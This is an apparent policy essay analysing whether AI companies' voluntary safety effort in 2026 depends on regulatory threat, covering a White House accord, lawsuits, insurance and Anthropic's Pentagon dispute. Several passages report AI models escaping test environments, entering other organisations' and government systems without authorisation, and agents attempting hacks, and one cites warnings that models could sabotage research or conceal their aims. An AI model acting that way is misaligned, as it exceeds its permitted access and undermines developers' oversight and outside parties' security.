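The Commerce Department's order suspending Claude Fable 5 was a much blunter signal, because it affected a product Anthropic had just released and came without a new AI law from Congress. The threat of regulation can evidently come from powers the government already has. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) observed on 25 June that the White House, despite its commitment to deregulation, hadn't hesitated to take a regulatory approach to Anthropic, and that the company had refused to give in to pressure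 to remove protections from its technology.

That refusal complicates the theory. A company responds to a threat in whatever way it expects will end the threat. If officials are angry that it has too many safeguards, it can placate them by removing some. Competitors also learn little about the rules they might face when the government acts against a single company with which it is already at odds.

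### The summer incidents and the call to slow down

The Hugging Face breach was one of several incidents. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), by September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident. The news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website.

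These incidents also revealed details about safety effort that outsiders normally can't see and that a count of published frameworks would miss. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report based on OpenAI's internal emails. According to the report, staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the breach, and executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

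In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay with a three-step plan. First, companies would give outside "embedded evaluators" roughly the access an employee has. Second, democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI development. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Other AI leaders then supported slowing down, and Trump invited several of them to the White House.

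### What the companies signed on 29 September

The resulting document goes by two names. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes most of the text, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and the American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents, has a copy under that name. The signatories, the four layers of controls and the sentence about future laws are the same in both. Some reporters counted one page and others two, probably because the second page contains only signatures. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, rather than for AI that surpasses people, and that he ordered federal agencies to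 adopt it on the same day as the accord.

Trump signed the accord with the heads of five companies: Elon Musk (xAI), Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips the others use). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for a sixth. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 pledges but not this accord. Each signatory promises four layers of controls, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes almost in full.

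| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, especially on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Make sure they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems |
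| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the same controls work as intended |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board of directors | Oversee all these groups, receive their reports and make sure the company fixes what they find |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve.

The structure is sensible and familiar from banking and accounting, where the people who check a control are separate from those who run it. But none of the layers has a deadline, a danger threshold, or a duty to publish the auditor's findings. The auditor checks whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a developer could pass with a single weak control that works as designed.

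Much of the accord's content was also already required by law or soon would be, such as risk evaluations in the European Union and outside audits in Illinois. For the companies these laws cover, part of the accord is compliance with current law and part is preparation for upcoming law. The independent board committee seems to go furthest beyond the state laws' main requirements.

### A threat with the president against it

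The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. The agencies he said would deal with bad actors included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noticed, not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers. The accord could still have some legal effect in California, because a signatory that falsely claimed to have these controls might break the state's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

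The signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and promise to carry them out whether or not a law requires it. But Trump still opposed federal legislation when they signed. The vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that progress in AI had made an earlier congressional plan obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

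In 2023 the government called the pledges a first step towards binding rules. In 2026 Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start", but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

A weak threat can still explain the signatures, since signing cost so little. Suppose a developer saw a 5 percent chance of a federal licensing law before the end of Trump's term and thought the law would cost it $400 million. Its expected cost would be $20 million. If the accord reduced the chance of a law only from 5 percent to 3, it would still save the developer an expected $8 million. A company that already has most of the four layers might spend $5 million on the rest, so it would gain. A company with none of them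 might need to spend $60 million, which the threat wouldn't justify. But with no enforcement it could sign anyway and do very little, so the signatures alone don't distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest why a joint signing might be politically useful despite its modest content. Participants cared more about how many companies joined a programme than about how strict it was. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, which weakens the effect a little, but most people would probably recognise the six signatories as the AI industry.

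The administration may have needed the accord more than the companies did. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes mounting calls for tighter guardrails. A president who opposes legislation benefits from showing that the problem is under control, because the alternative may be vetoing a popular bill. The economic models include a regulator that threatens a law to get voluntary effort, but not a government that wants voluntary effort to help it resist pressure for a law. That motive would explain why Trump asked for so little.

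Commentators disagreed mainly about whether self-regulation could ever be enough. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution about a week before the signing, Wheeler argued that government needs to make sure AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. Wheeler wasn't commenting on the accord, but it doesn't meet that objection because the companies choose their own controls and auditors. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce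 the risks.

### What the signatories have done since

Anthropic has done the most in public. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, which Amodei says resembles what the accord calls for across the industry. But the accord is weaker, because it doesn't promise outside auditors the access an employee has. Anthropic made its commitment before the White House meeting, so the accord can't have caused it. In October, after reporting that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That is a sacrifice, because it makes tests of AI agents less realistic.

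On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay its next training run. Johnson reports that a release was postponed for six weeks to deal with security, which may be the same decision. Either kind of delay is much stronger evidence of effort than a signature, because the developer loses sales or falls behind its competitors while the delay lasts. But the delay is much weaker than the pause commitment Anthropic dropped in February, since the company chose the length itself and can resume regardless of what its competitors do.

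OpenAI published proposals the same day. Proposals are easy to publish, and they count as voluntary effort only if OpenAI acts on them before a law requires it to.

There is much less public evidence that Google, Meta, xAI or Nvidia changed anything because of the accord. They may still have acted, since an internal team or a new board committee can start work without an announcement. xAI would be the most informative company to watch, because keeping the promise would require a visible change there. In the summer, reviewers for the AI Safety Index had found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

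### Whether the threat or the incidents came first

The core prediction is that effort rises after the threat does, but some of it rose earlier. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, before the White House's draft order, the Commerce Department's action and the summer's breaches, so at least one developer will restrain itself without a growing federal threat or a public accident. The testing agreements that followed in May fit the prediction, although they required little of the companies beyond access to their models.

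Events in June and early July fit the theory less well. The threat had grown, especially for Anthropic, and the breaches had not yet become a public crisis. Yet Anthropic's policy revision of 8 July was mostly technical. Nor does the NYT's account of OpenAI suggest that the renewed federal threat had made the company more careful, though the emails may date from before June. Large companies can't be expected to change their practices much in a few weeks, so this counts only slightly against the prediction.

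Most of the new effort came after the breaches and addressed the same problems. In the accord, the companies promised to stop their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, which Biden's pledges had not covered in those terms. Anthropic cut off internet access because its models had misused it. A company trying only to prevent a licensing law would have had more reason to offer something like licensing, such as government approval before release.

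An incident can lead a company to do more on safety by increasing the threat of regulation, because frightened critics push harder for a law. But it also shows the company that its controls are failing, alarms customers and staff, and exposes the company to lawsuits. All these effects begin on the same day, so the timing of the company's response isn't enough to tell which of them caused it.

Trump's attitude to legislation affected all six signatories, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed an incident. All six should have responded if incidents mattered mainly by raising the threat of a law, whereas these three should have done more than the rest if incidents mattered by exposing a company's own failures. Anthropic clearly did more, and OpenAI did at least something, while Meta's response is hard to see. This is slight evidence that exposing a company's failures has a direct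 effect, but Anthropic was the most safety-minded of the six before the incidents, so it might have done more anyway.

The November midterm elections come closer to a clean test, because they raised the threat of regulation without any accident. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. If a developer had put the chance of a costly federal law by 2029 at 10 percent before the election and 25 percent after it, the threat would have become two and a half times as large without any change in the technology.

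Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposals followed within the month, which is consistent with the prediction. But Anthropic had announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, which is a good reason to delay under any government. The other four signatories faced the same election results and did nothing comparable in public. It is too early to say more, because the new Congress doesn't sit until January 2027.

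### The antitrust suit

Even a developer that wants to slow down may be unable to arrange it with its competitors. On 18 September, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI). They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

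American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, not matching decisions they make separately, so the subscribers would have to show more than that several executives favoured the same thing. Even if the suit fails, it could discourage joint restraint, because each company's lawyers will want to avoid anything that looks like coordination.

In a hypothetical example, a three-month delay costs a developer $500 million if its competitors carry on and $100 million if they all wait. An agreement to wait would therefore save it $400 million. If the agreement also brings a one-in-five chance of having to pay $2 billion in damages, the expected legal cost is $400 million, which cancels the saving. A law that made every developer wait would cost the developer only the $100 million.

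Antitrust risk may have shaped the accord, in which the companies accept that each is "responsible for developing its own technology safely". They promise to meet about standards but make no commitment to slow down together. The risk also helps explain why Anthropic presents its delay and its embedded evaluators as decisions it made alone. The legal position may not improve soon. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption for AI safety, although they welcomed guidance from regulators.

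### Companies that ask for binding rules

Several signatories have asked for regulation, although the theory of preemptive self-regulation assumes that companies would rather avoid it. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the main state laws, and Google supports mandatory audits. Amodei went furthest in November, when he outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controls on the overall pace of frontier development.

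Anthropic may sincerely want regulation. The company adopted embedded evaluators before asking for a law on them, and it asked for regulation in years when it had little prospect of getting any. Amodei also published this more demanding list in the same month that voters made a law more likely, when a company that had been bluffing would have had a reason to go quiet. But a veto was still likely, so the request remained fairly safe. The antitrust example shows that a careful company also has a selfish reason to want a law, since a law would let it slow down with the least harm to its business.

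It is also possible that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its competitors more, as in Denicolò's model. A company that already writes long risk reports and hosts evaluators would find a law requiring them cheap, while xAI would find it expensive. Amodei's support for export controls points the same way, since these hold back Chinese developers. (Cooperation with China, the other half of that step, has less official support. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) appeared three days after the accord, though the White House had recently taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.)

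The speed limits could count for or against this suspicion, depending on how a law defined them. Suppose the leading developer's models score 100 on some measure and improve by 10 percent a quarter, while a competitor's score 80 and improve by 20 percent. With no limit, the competitor overtakes the leader in the third quarter, by 138 to 133. If a law caps everyone's improvement at 5 percent a quarter, the leader is still ahead in the third quarter, by 116 to 93. If it instead forbids any score above 110, both reach the limit by the second quarter and the leader loses its advantage. Anthropic is, by Amodei's account, among the leaders, so its support for a ceiling would be good evidence of sincerity, and much better evidence than its support for a limit on the rate of improvement.

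OpenAI's requests, like its support for the Illinois bill, look more like attempts to shape a law it expects anyway. Other companies could use the accord in the same way, because it includes a sentence about codification and legislators could adopt its text, which contains no thresholds and no pause. California's legislators drew on companies' safety frameworks in much the same way, so developers have reason to think this approach works.

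This explanation favours the theory most, since softening a law also counts as preemptive self-regulation. It fits Anthropic less well, since Amodei's outline would be much stricter than anything in the accord. It would fit Meta if the company used the accord to argue against government review of models before release, which it already opposes. In January the new Congress can start writing bills, and the companies will have to take positions on particular clauses, including some that would cost them more than their competitors.

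## Evidence for motives other than regulatory threat

Lawsuits, customers, employees, investors and the founders' own beliefs could all keep companies working on safety after the threat of regulation has receded. These motives are usually hard to separate from fear of regulation, because they mostly push a developer in the same direction. In early 2026, however, Anthropic refused when the federal government pressed it to be less restrictive.

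### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). At the end of February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) valued at $200 million. OpenAI signed a contract on the day the Pentagon's deadline expired and said it had secured the safeguards Anthropic had wanted, 9to5Mac reports. The following week the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a power the government normally keeps for foreign adversaries, according to the Bloomberg Government article.

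No law required either limit, so keeping them counts as voluntary effort, although the one on surveillance protects civil liberties more than safety. Preemptive self-regulation doesn't explain Anthropic's decision to keep them, because dropping them would have placated the government. Anthropic may have been thinking of a later government with different views, but it was accepting a definite loss for a very uncertain benefit.

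The courts disagreed about why the government had punished Anthropic. The company challenged two "supply chain risk" designations made under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that one was unlawful retaliation against a critic, though a Pentagon official said afterwards that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

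If Lin is right, a developer can lose business by criticising the government. The appeals judges' reasoning suggests instead that it can lose business because of its safeguards. They cited occasions when restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing what government users asked. If the judges are right, a developer that wants defence contracts has a reason to weaken its safeguards, or at least to sell the government a version without them.

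### What Anthropic lost and gained

The contract was a small loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so $200 million is a little over 1 percent of one quarter's sales. The designation threatened much more, because it could also stop defence contractors from using Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first announced it in terms so broad that, taken literally, they would have barred Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Anthropic told a judge that billions of dollars were at stake, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

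Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that businesses were putting "pencils down" on Anthropic projects. Most must have resumed them, since Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent between the second and third quarters, though it might have grown faster without the dispute. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still warned in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

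Anthropic also gained a lot of attention. The day after it lost the contract, Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States, though the long-term effect on the business was unclear (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that free active users had increased by over 60 percent since the start of the year and daily sign-ups had quadrupled, although some of that growth came before the dispute. 9to5Mac cites reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the earlier rate.

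New free users replace a contract's revenue only if some of them start paying. Assuming a subscription price of $20 a month, Anthropic would need about 833,000 new subscribers for a year to bring in $200 million. If one free user in 20 subscribes, it would need about 17 million new free users. This is possible, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on it when it refused the Pentagon's terms, so the publicity was probably more of a lucky result than a motive.

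The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for some kinds of restraint, but events that week also suggest limits. Three days before Anthropic lost the contract, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without the unconditional pause commitment. Anthropic argued that pausing alone achieves little if competitors carry on. It refused the contract even though the same argument could apply there, since a competitor signed one the same day.

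One possible explanation is that Anthropic's leaders thought taking part in surveillance was worse than keeping up with competitors in a race. Another is that a pause would cost much more than giving up the contract. If revenue kept growing by 45 percent a quarter, a pause that only stopped the growth for one quarter would cost about $7.6 billion, almost 40 times the value of the contract. A company can sincerely care enough about safety to give up hundreds of millions of dollars but not several billion.

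### Lawsuits

A developer that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Most claims against AI companies rest on existing state law, so this motive should remain even if the federal government pulls back from regulating AI. It should also lead companies to put most of their effort into preventing the harms that people can sue over.

Something like this has happened with chatbots and teenagers. By June 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI had settled the cases against it, and Florida had sued OpenAI. Courts had also refused to give chatbots the protection of Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for what their users post (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). In August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT coaches users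 to harm themselves and others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also reports dozens of private suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

The order of events fits the liability explanation, but it doesn't rule out the threat of regulation, because politicians were also campaigning for rules on children's use of chatbots. It's also unclear whether the safeguards are voluntary, because negligence law already requires companies to take reasonable care, though it doesn't specify which parental controls that involves.

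The sums at stake in these lawsuits are large enough to matter. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the eight states' claims resemble those Meta had recently settled over social media. States won $942 million from Meta, more than 900 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's frontier AI law. Federal agencies are also still enforcing some existing law. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic disclosed an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission in its prospectus.

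The suit over the Hugging Face breach concerns risks closer to those that safety frameworks cover. A public interest law group filed it on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), the same day six companies signed the White House accord. The group argues that OpenAI broke California law by failing to control hundreds of agents that it knew lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking anyone again. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). If the group wins, the court could impose an enforceable limit on OpenAI's agents, which the accord doesn't do.

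When a lawsuit depends on what a company knew, its internal warnings and test results become evidence for the plaintiff, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to write down less and publish less. Lawsuits therefore give developers a stronger reason to build safeguards than to disclose how well they work.

They also give companies too little reason to prevent the very largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose it saw a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm would be $1 billion, but the expected payment from that money would be only $131 million. A $500 million precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for society but not for the company, unless its owners also counted the loss of the company itself, which they probably would, at least in part.

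### Insurance

Insurers could in principle do some of a regulator's work by charging AI companies less if they test their models well, just as they already charge factories less for having sprinklers. But many insurers are trying to avoid the risk altogether. In August 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude AI from coverage. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most policyholders hadn't checked theirs, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the new wording covers (*Arising Out of AI?*).

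These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they can affect developers indirectly, since a customer without insurance has more reason to want the developer to cover its losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic has agreed to uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. A developer that has made such promises to customers has a good reason to prevent failures that could lead to claims.

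Anthropic also disclosed that insurance for its directors was becoming more expensive and that insurance hadn't fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but it shows that a developer may have to pay for a large loss itself. That prospect should make the developer more careful, but no insurer then inspects its work.

Insurance against an AI catastrophe may be unavailable at any price. Anthropic warned investors that the damage could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, could cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to build a proper AI insurance market, mainly so that businesses will adopt AI faster. Such a market might also make developers act more safely if insurers demanded good testing, but insurance mostly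 didn't have this effect in 2025 and 2026.

### Customers

Business customers mostly want protection against failures that would hurt them, such as leaked data, outages and wrong answers. This may be why IBM and Writer, which sell AI to businesses, gained so many points on the Transparency Index in 2025 while companies with popular chatbots lost points. Both companies' customers could ask where the training data came from without a threat of federal regulation.

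A bank choosing a model has much less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon than to ask whether it is reliable and keeps data secure. The bank wouldn't bear much of the harm from a weapon and couldn't easily check the answer. Customer demand should therefore keep up work on reliability and data security when the regulatory threat falls, but do little for tests of catastrophic risk.

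It is hard to tell from Anthropic's sales whether safety wins contracts, because the company has had some of the best models as well as the best safety grades. It has grown very fast, but its growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to complaints about several Claude models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and problems with how Anthropic retains Fable users' data. If most customers had chosen Claude for its safety, a better model from OpenAI shouldn't have mattered so much. Customers may still choose the safer of two models of similar quality.

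The Pentagon was a customer too, and it wanted fewer restrictions. So customer demand can work against safety effort, particularly when the customer is a government that has stopped threatening regulation.

### Employees

Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and many of them care about safety. Amodei argues that this lets Anthropic improve its competitors' practices. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

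This seems plausible, and if it is right, good practices could spread without any regulatory threat. But Amodei has an obvious incentive to believe that Anthropic improves the industry, and companies can become interested in a practice without spending money on it. The claim would be much stronger if he named the practices and said when competitors adopted them.

Dozens of researchers from OpenAI and Google publicly supported Anthropic, a direct competitor, by writing to the judge in the Pentagon dispute. Employees of both companies also filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit. OpenAI still kept its Pentagon contract. Its claim to have secured similar safeguards may have been partly for its staff's benefit. If so, employees influenced the terms but couldn't stop the deal.

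A public resignation is a stronger form of protest and alerts people outside the company, but it has the serious drawback of removing someone who would have objected to the next shortcut. Jan Leike, who with Ilya Sutskever had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. He resigned under Biden, when the regulatory threat was high, so he can't have been reacting to the federal retreat.

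Employees do not always side with caution either. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had a duty to put the company's mission ahead of profit, dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Their reasons varied, but employees who own shares lose money when their company slows down, and this conflict of interest grows as the shares become more valuable.

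### Reputation and investors

The rush to download Claude shows that the public can reward restraint, but in this case the restraint was a refusal that was easy to understand and on the front pages. Few people would have changed apps because one company had tested its model for two weeks longer than another. Concern for reputation should therefore sustain visible commitments when the regulatory threat falls, but it doesn't stop a company from cutting work that nobody outside would notice.

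Investors have funded Anthropic even though it says it won't always maximise profit. It had raised $141 billion by the time of its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz, and a group of "values-led investors" supported it in the D.C. Circuit. But investors may have invested for the growth and tolerated the safety work. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's duty to balance profit against its mission could lead some of them to value the shares less.

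Anthropic was frank with investors about the dangers. Its prospectus devoted 69,800 words to risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But a long list of risks isn't safety effort. It takes little work to write, and it protects a company from later claims that it misled shareholders.

Investors could also push a company to do less safety work when the government is hostile to restrictions. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the government's actions and attitude towards the company could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation. A shareholder who reads this might well want management to get on better with the administration.

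### Conviction and control of the company

Amodei's concern about AI predates any serious prospect of regulating it. He was working on its risks by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, and Nolan reports that he puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Someone who believes this has a reason to spend money on safety whoever is president. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and the Pentagon dispute is at least one case where outsiders could see what it gave up.

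Anthropic's legal structure allows its leaders to act on such beliefs. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This permits them to sacrifice profit for safety but doesn't specify how much.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, is meant to keep the company to its mission. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of shares, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. He regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. On this reading, the structure protects the founders from outside shareholders but does little to stop them from abandoning the mission. Whether safety effort survives a federal retreat would therefore depend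 mostly on whether the founders stay committed to it.

Competition is the more likely threat to it. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its competitors unless its models can help build their successors. But the training delay Anthropic announced a month later suggests that it was willing to do a little more on its own than this reading implies.

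### Self-protection

Some safety work protects the developer as well as the public. A competitor with stolen model weights could copy a product that cost billions to build, and an agent that ignores its instructions may damage its owner's systems before anyone else's.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. It warns that a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend) could sabotage that work or introduce flaws into later models. It also says its models have become better at concealing their aims, which could make misalignment harder to measure. A company facing these risks would want to monitor its models even without the threat of regulation.

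Companies' motive to protect themselves should grow as they rely more on their own models, whatever happens to the regulatory threat. That motive could help explain why they became more open about protecting model weights in 2025 while disclosing less about training. But a company will spend on protecting itself only up to the value of what it might lose. If a thief used stolen weights to attack a hospital, most of the harm would fall on other people, and the developer has no selfish reason to pay for extra security to prevent that harm.

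### Three developers and one federal threat

Anthropic, Meta and xAI all faced the same federal retreat from AI safety rules, but by July 2026 their grades on the AI Safety Index were C+, D+ and F. That shared policy can't explain why their grades differed so much, unless the companies expected the same rules to cost them very different amounts.

A founder's stated beliefs don't explain the companies' grades either. xAI had a lower grade than both Anthropic and Meta, although Elon Musk, its founder, has warned about AI for years, signed a public call for a six-month pause in 2023 and supported California's strictest AI bill. If founders' statements were a good guide, xAI would resemble Anthropic much more than it resembles Meta.

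Anthropic seems to differ from the other two companies in having several motives that reinforce each other. It recruited people who care about safety and built its reputation on it, so it would lose staff and trust if it made large cuts to its safety work. xAI would lose much less, because it never had that reputation. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and depends less on selling AI to cautious businesses. Mark Zuckerberg also controls a majority of the votes, so he has less to fear from other shareholders. Meta's recent expensive lawsuits, however, should make it careful about harm to teenagers in particular. With only three companies to compare, this explanation is no more than plausible, and someone who knew the grades in advance could easily have made up a different one.

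The motives also support different kinds of work.

| Motive | Effort it can sustain without a regulatory threat | Effort it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Safeguards against misuse and against harm to identifiable people | Disclosure, and precautions against disasters too big to pay for |
| Insurance | Testing, if insurers demand it | Most effort, while insurers exclude AI |
| Customers | Reliability, data security and disclosure to buyers | Tests for catastrophic risk, and slowing down |
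| Employees | Testing and published safety research | Slowing down, if they own shares |
| Reputation and investors | Visible safeguards and public refusals | Testing that outsiders can't see, and slowing down |
| Conviction | Any of these, up to a cost the founders accept | Long delays while competitors continue |
| Self-protection | Security, and testing and monitoring of models used internally | Disclosure, and protection of outsiders |

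Apart from regulation, developers have the most motive to build safeguards against misuse, which reduce the risk of both lawsuits and bad publicity. This may be why developers kept adding safeguards in 2025, when the threat of federal regulation was at its lowest. They have less motive to disclose information and some motives not to, and the audits found the clearest declines in disclosure.

Slowing down is the hardest voluntary safety effort to sustain, because customers want better models and investors want growth. Conviction is the main motive for it. Even Anthropic's delays in November 2026 don't clearly show conviction, because a company that cared only about its own security might also have postponed a release.
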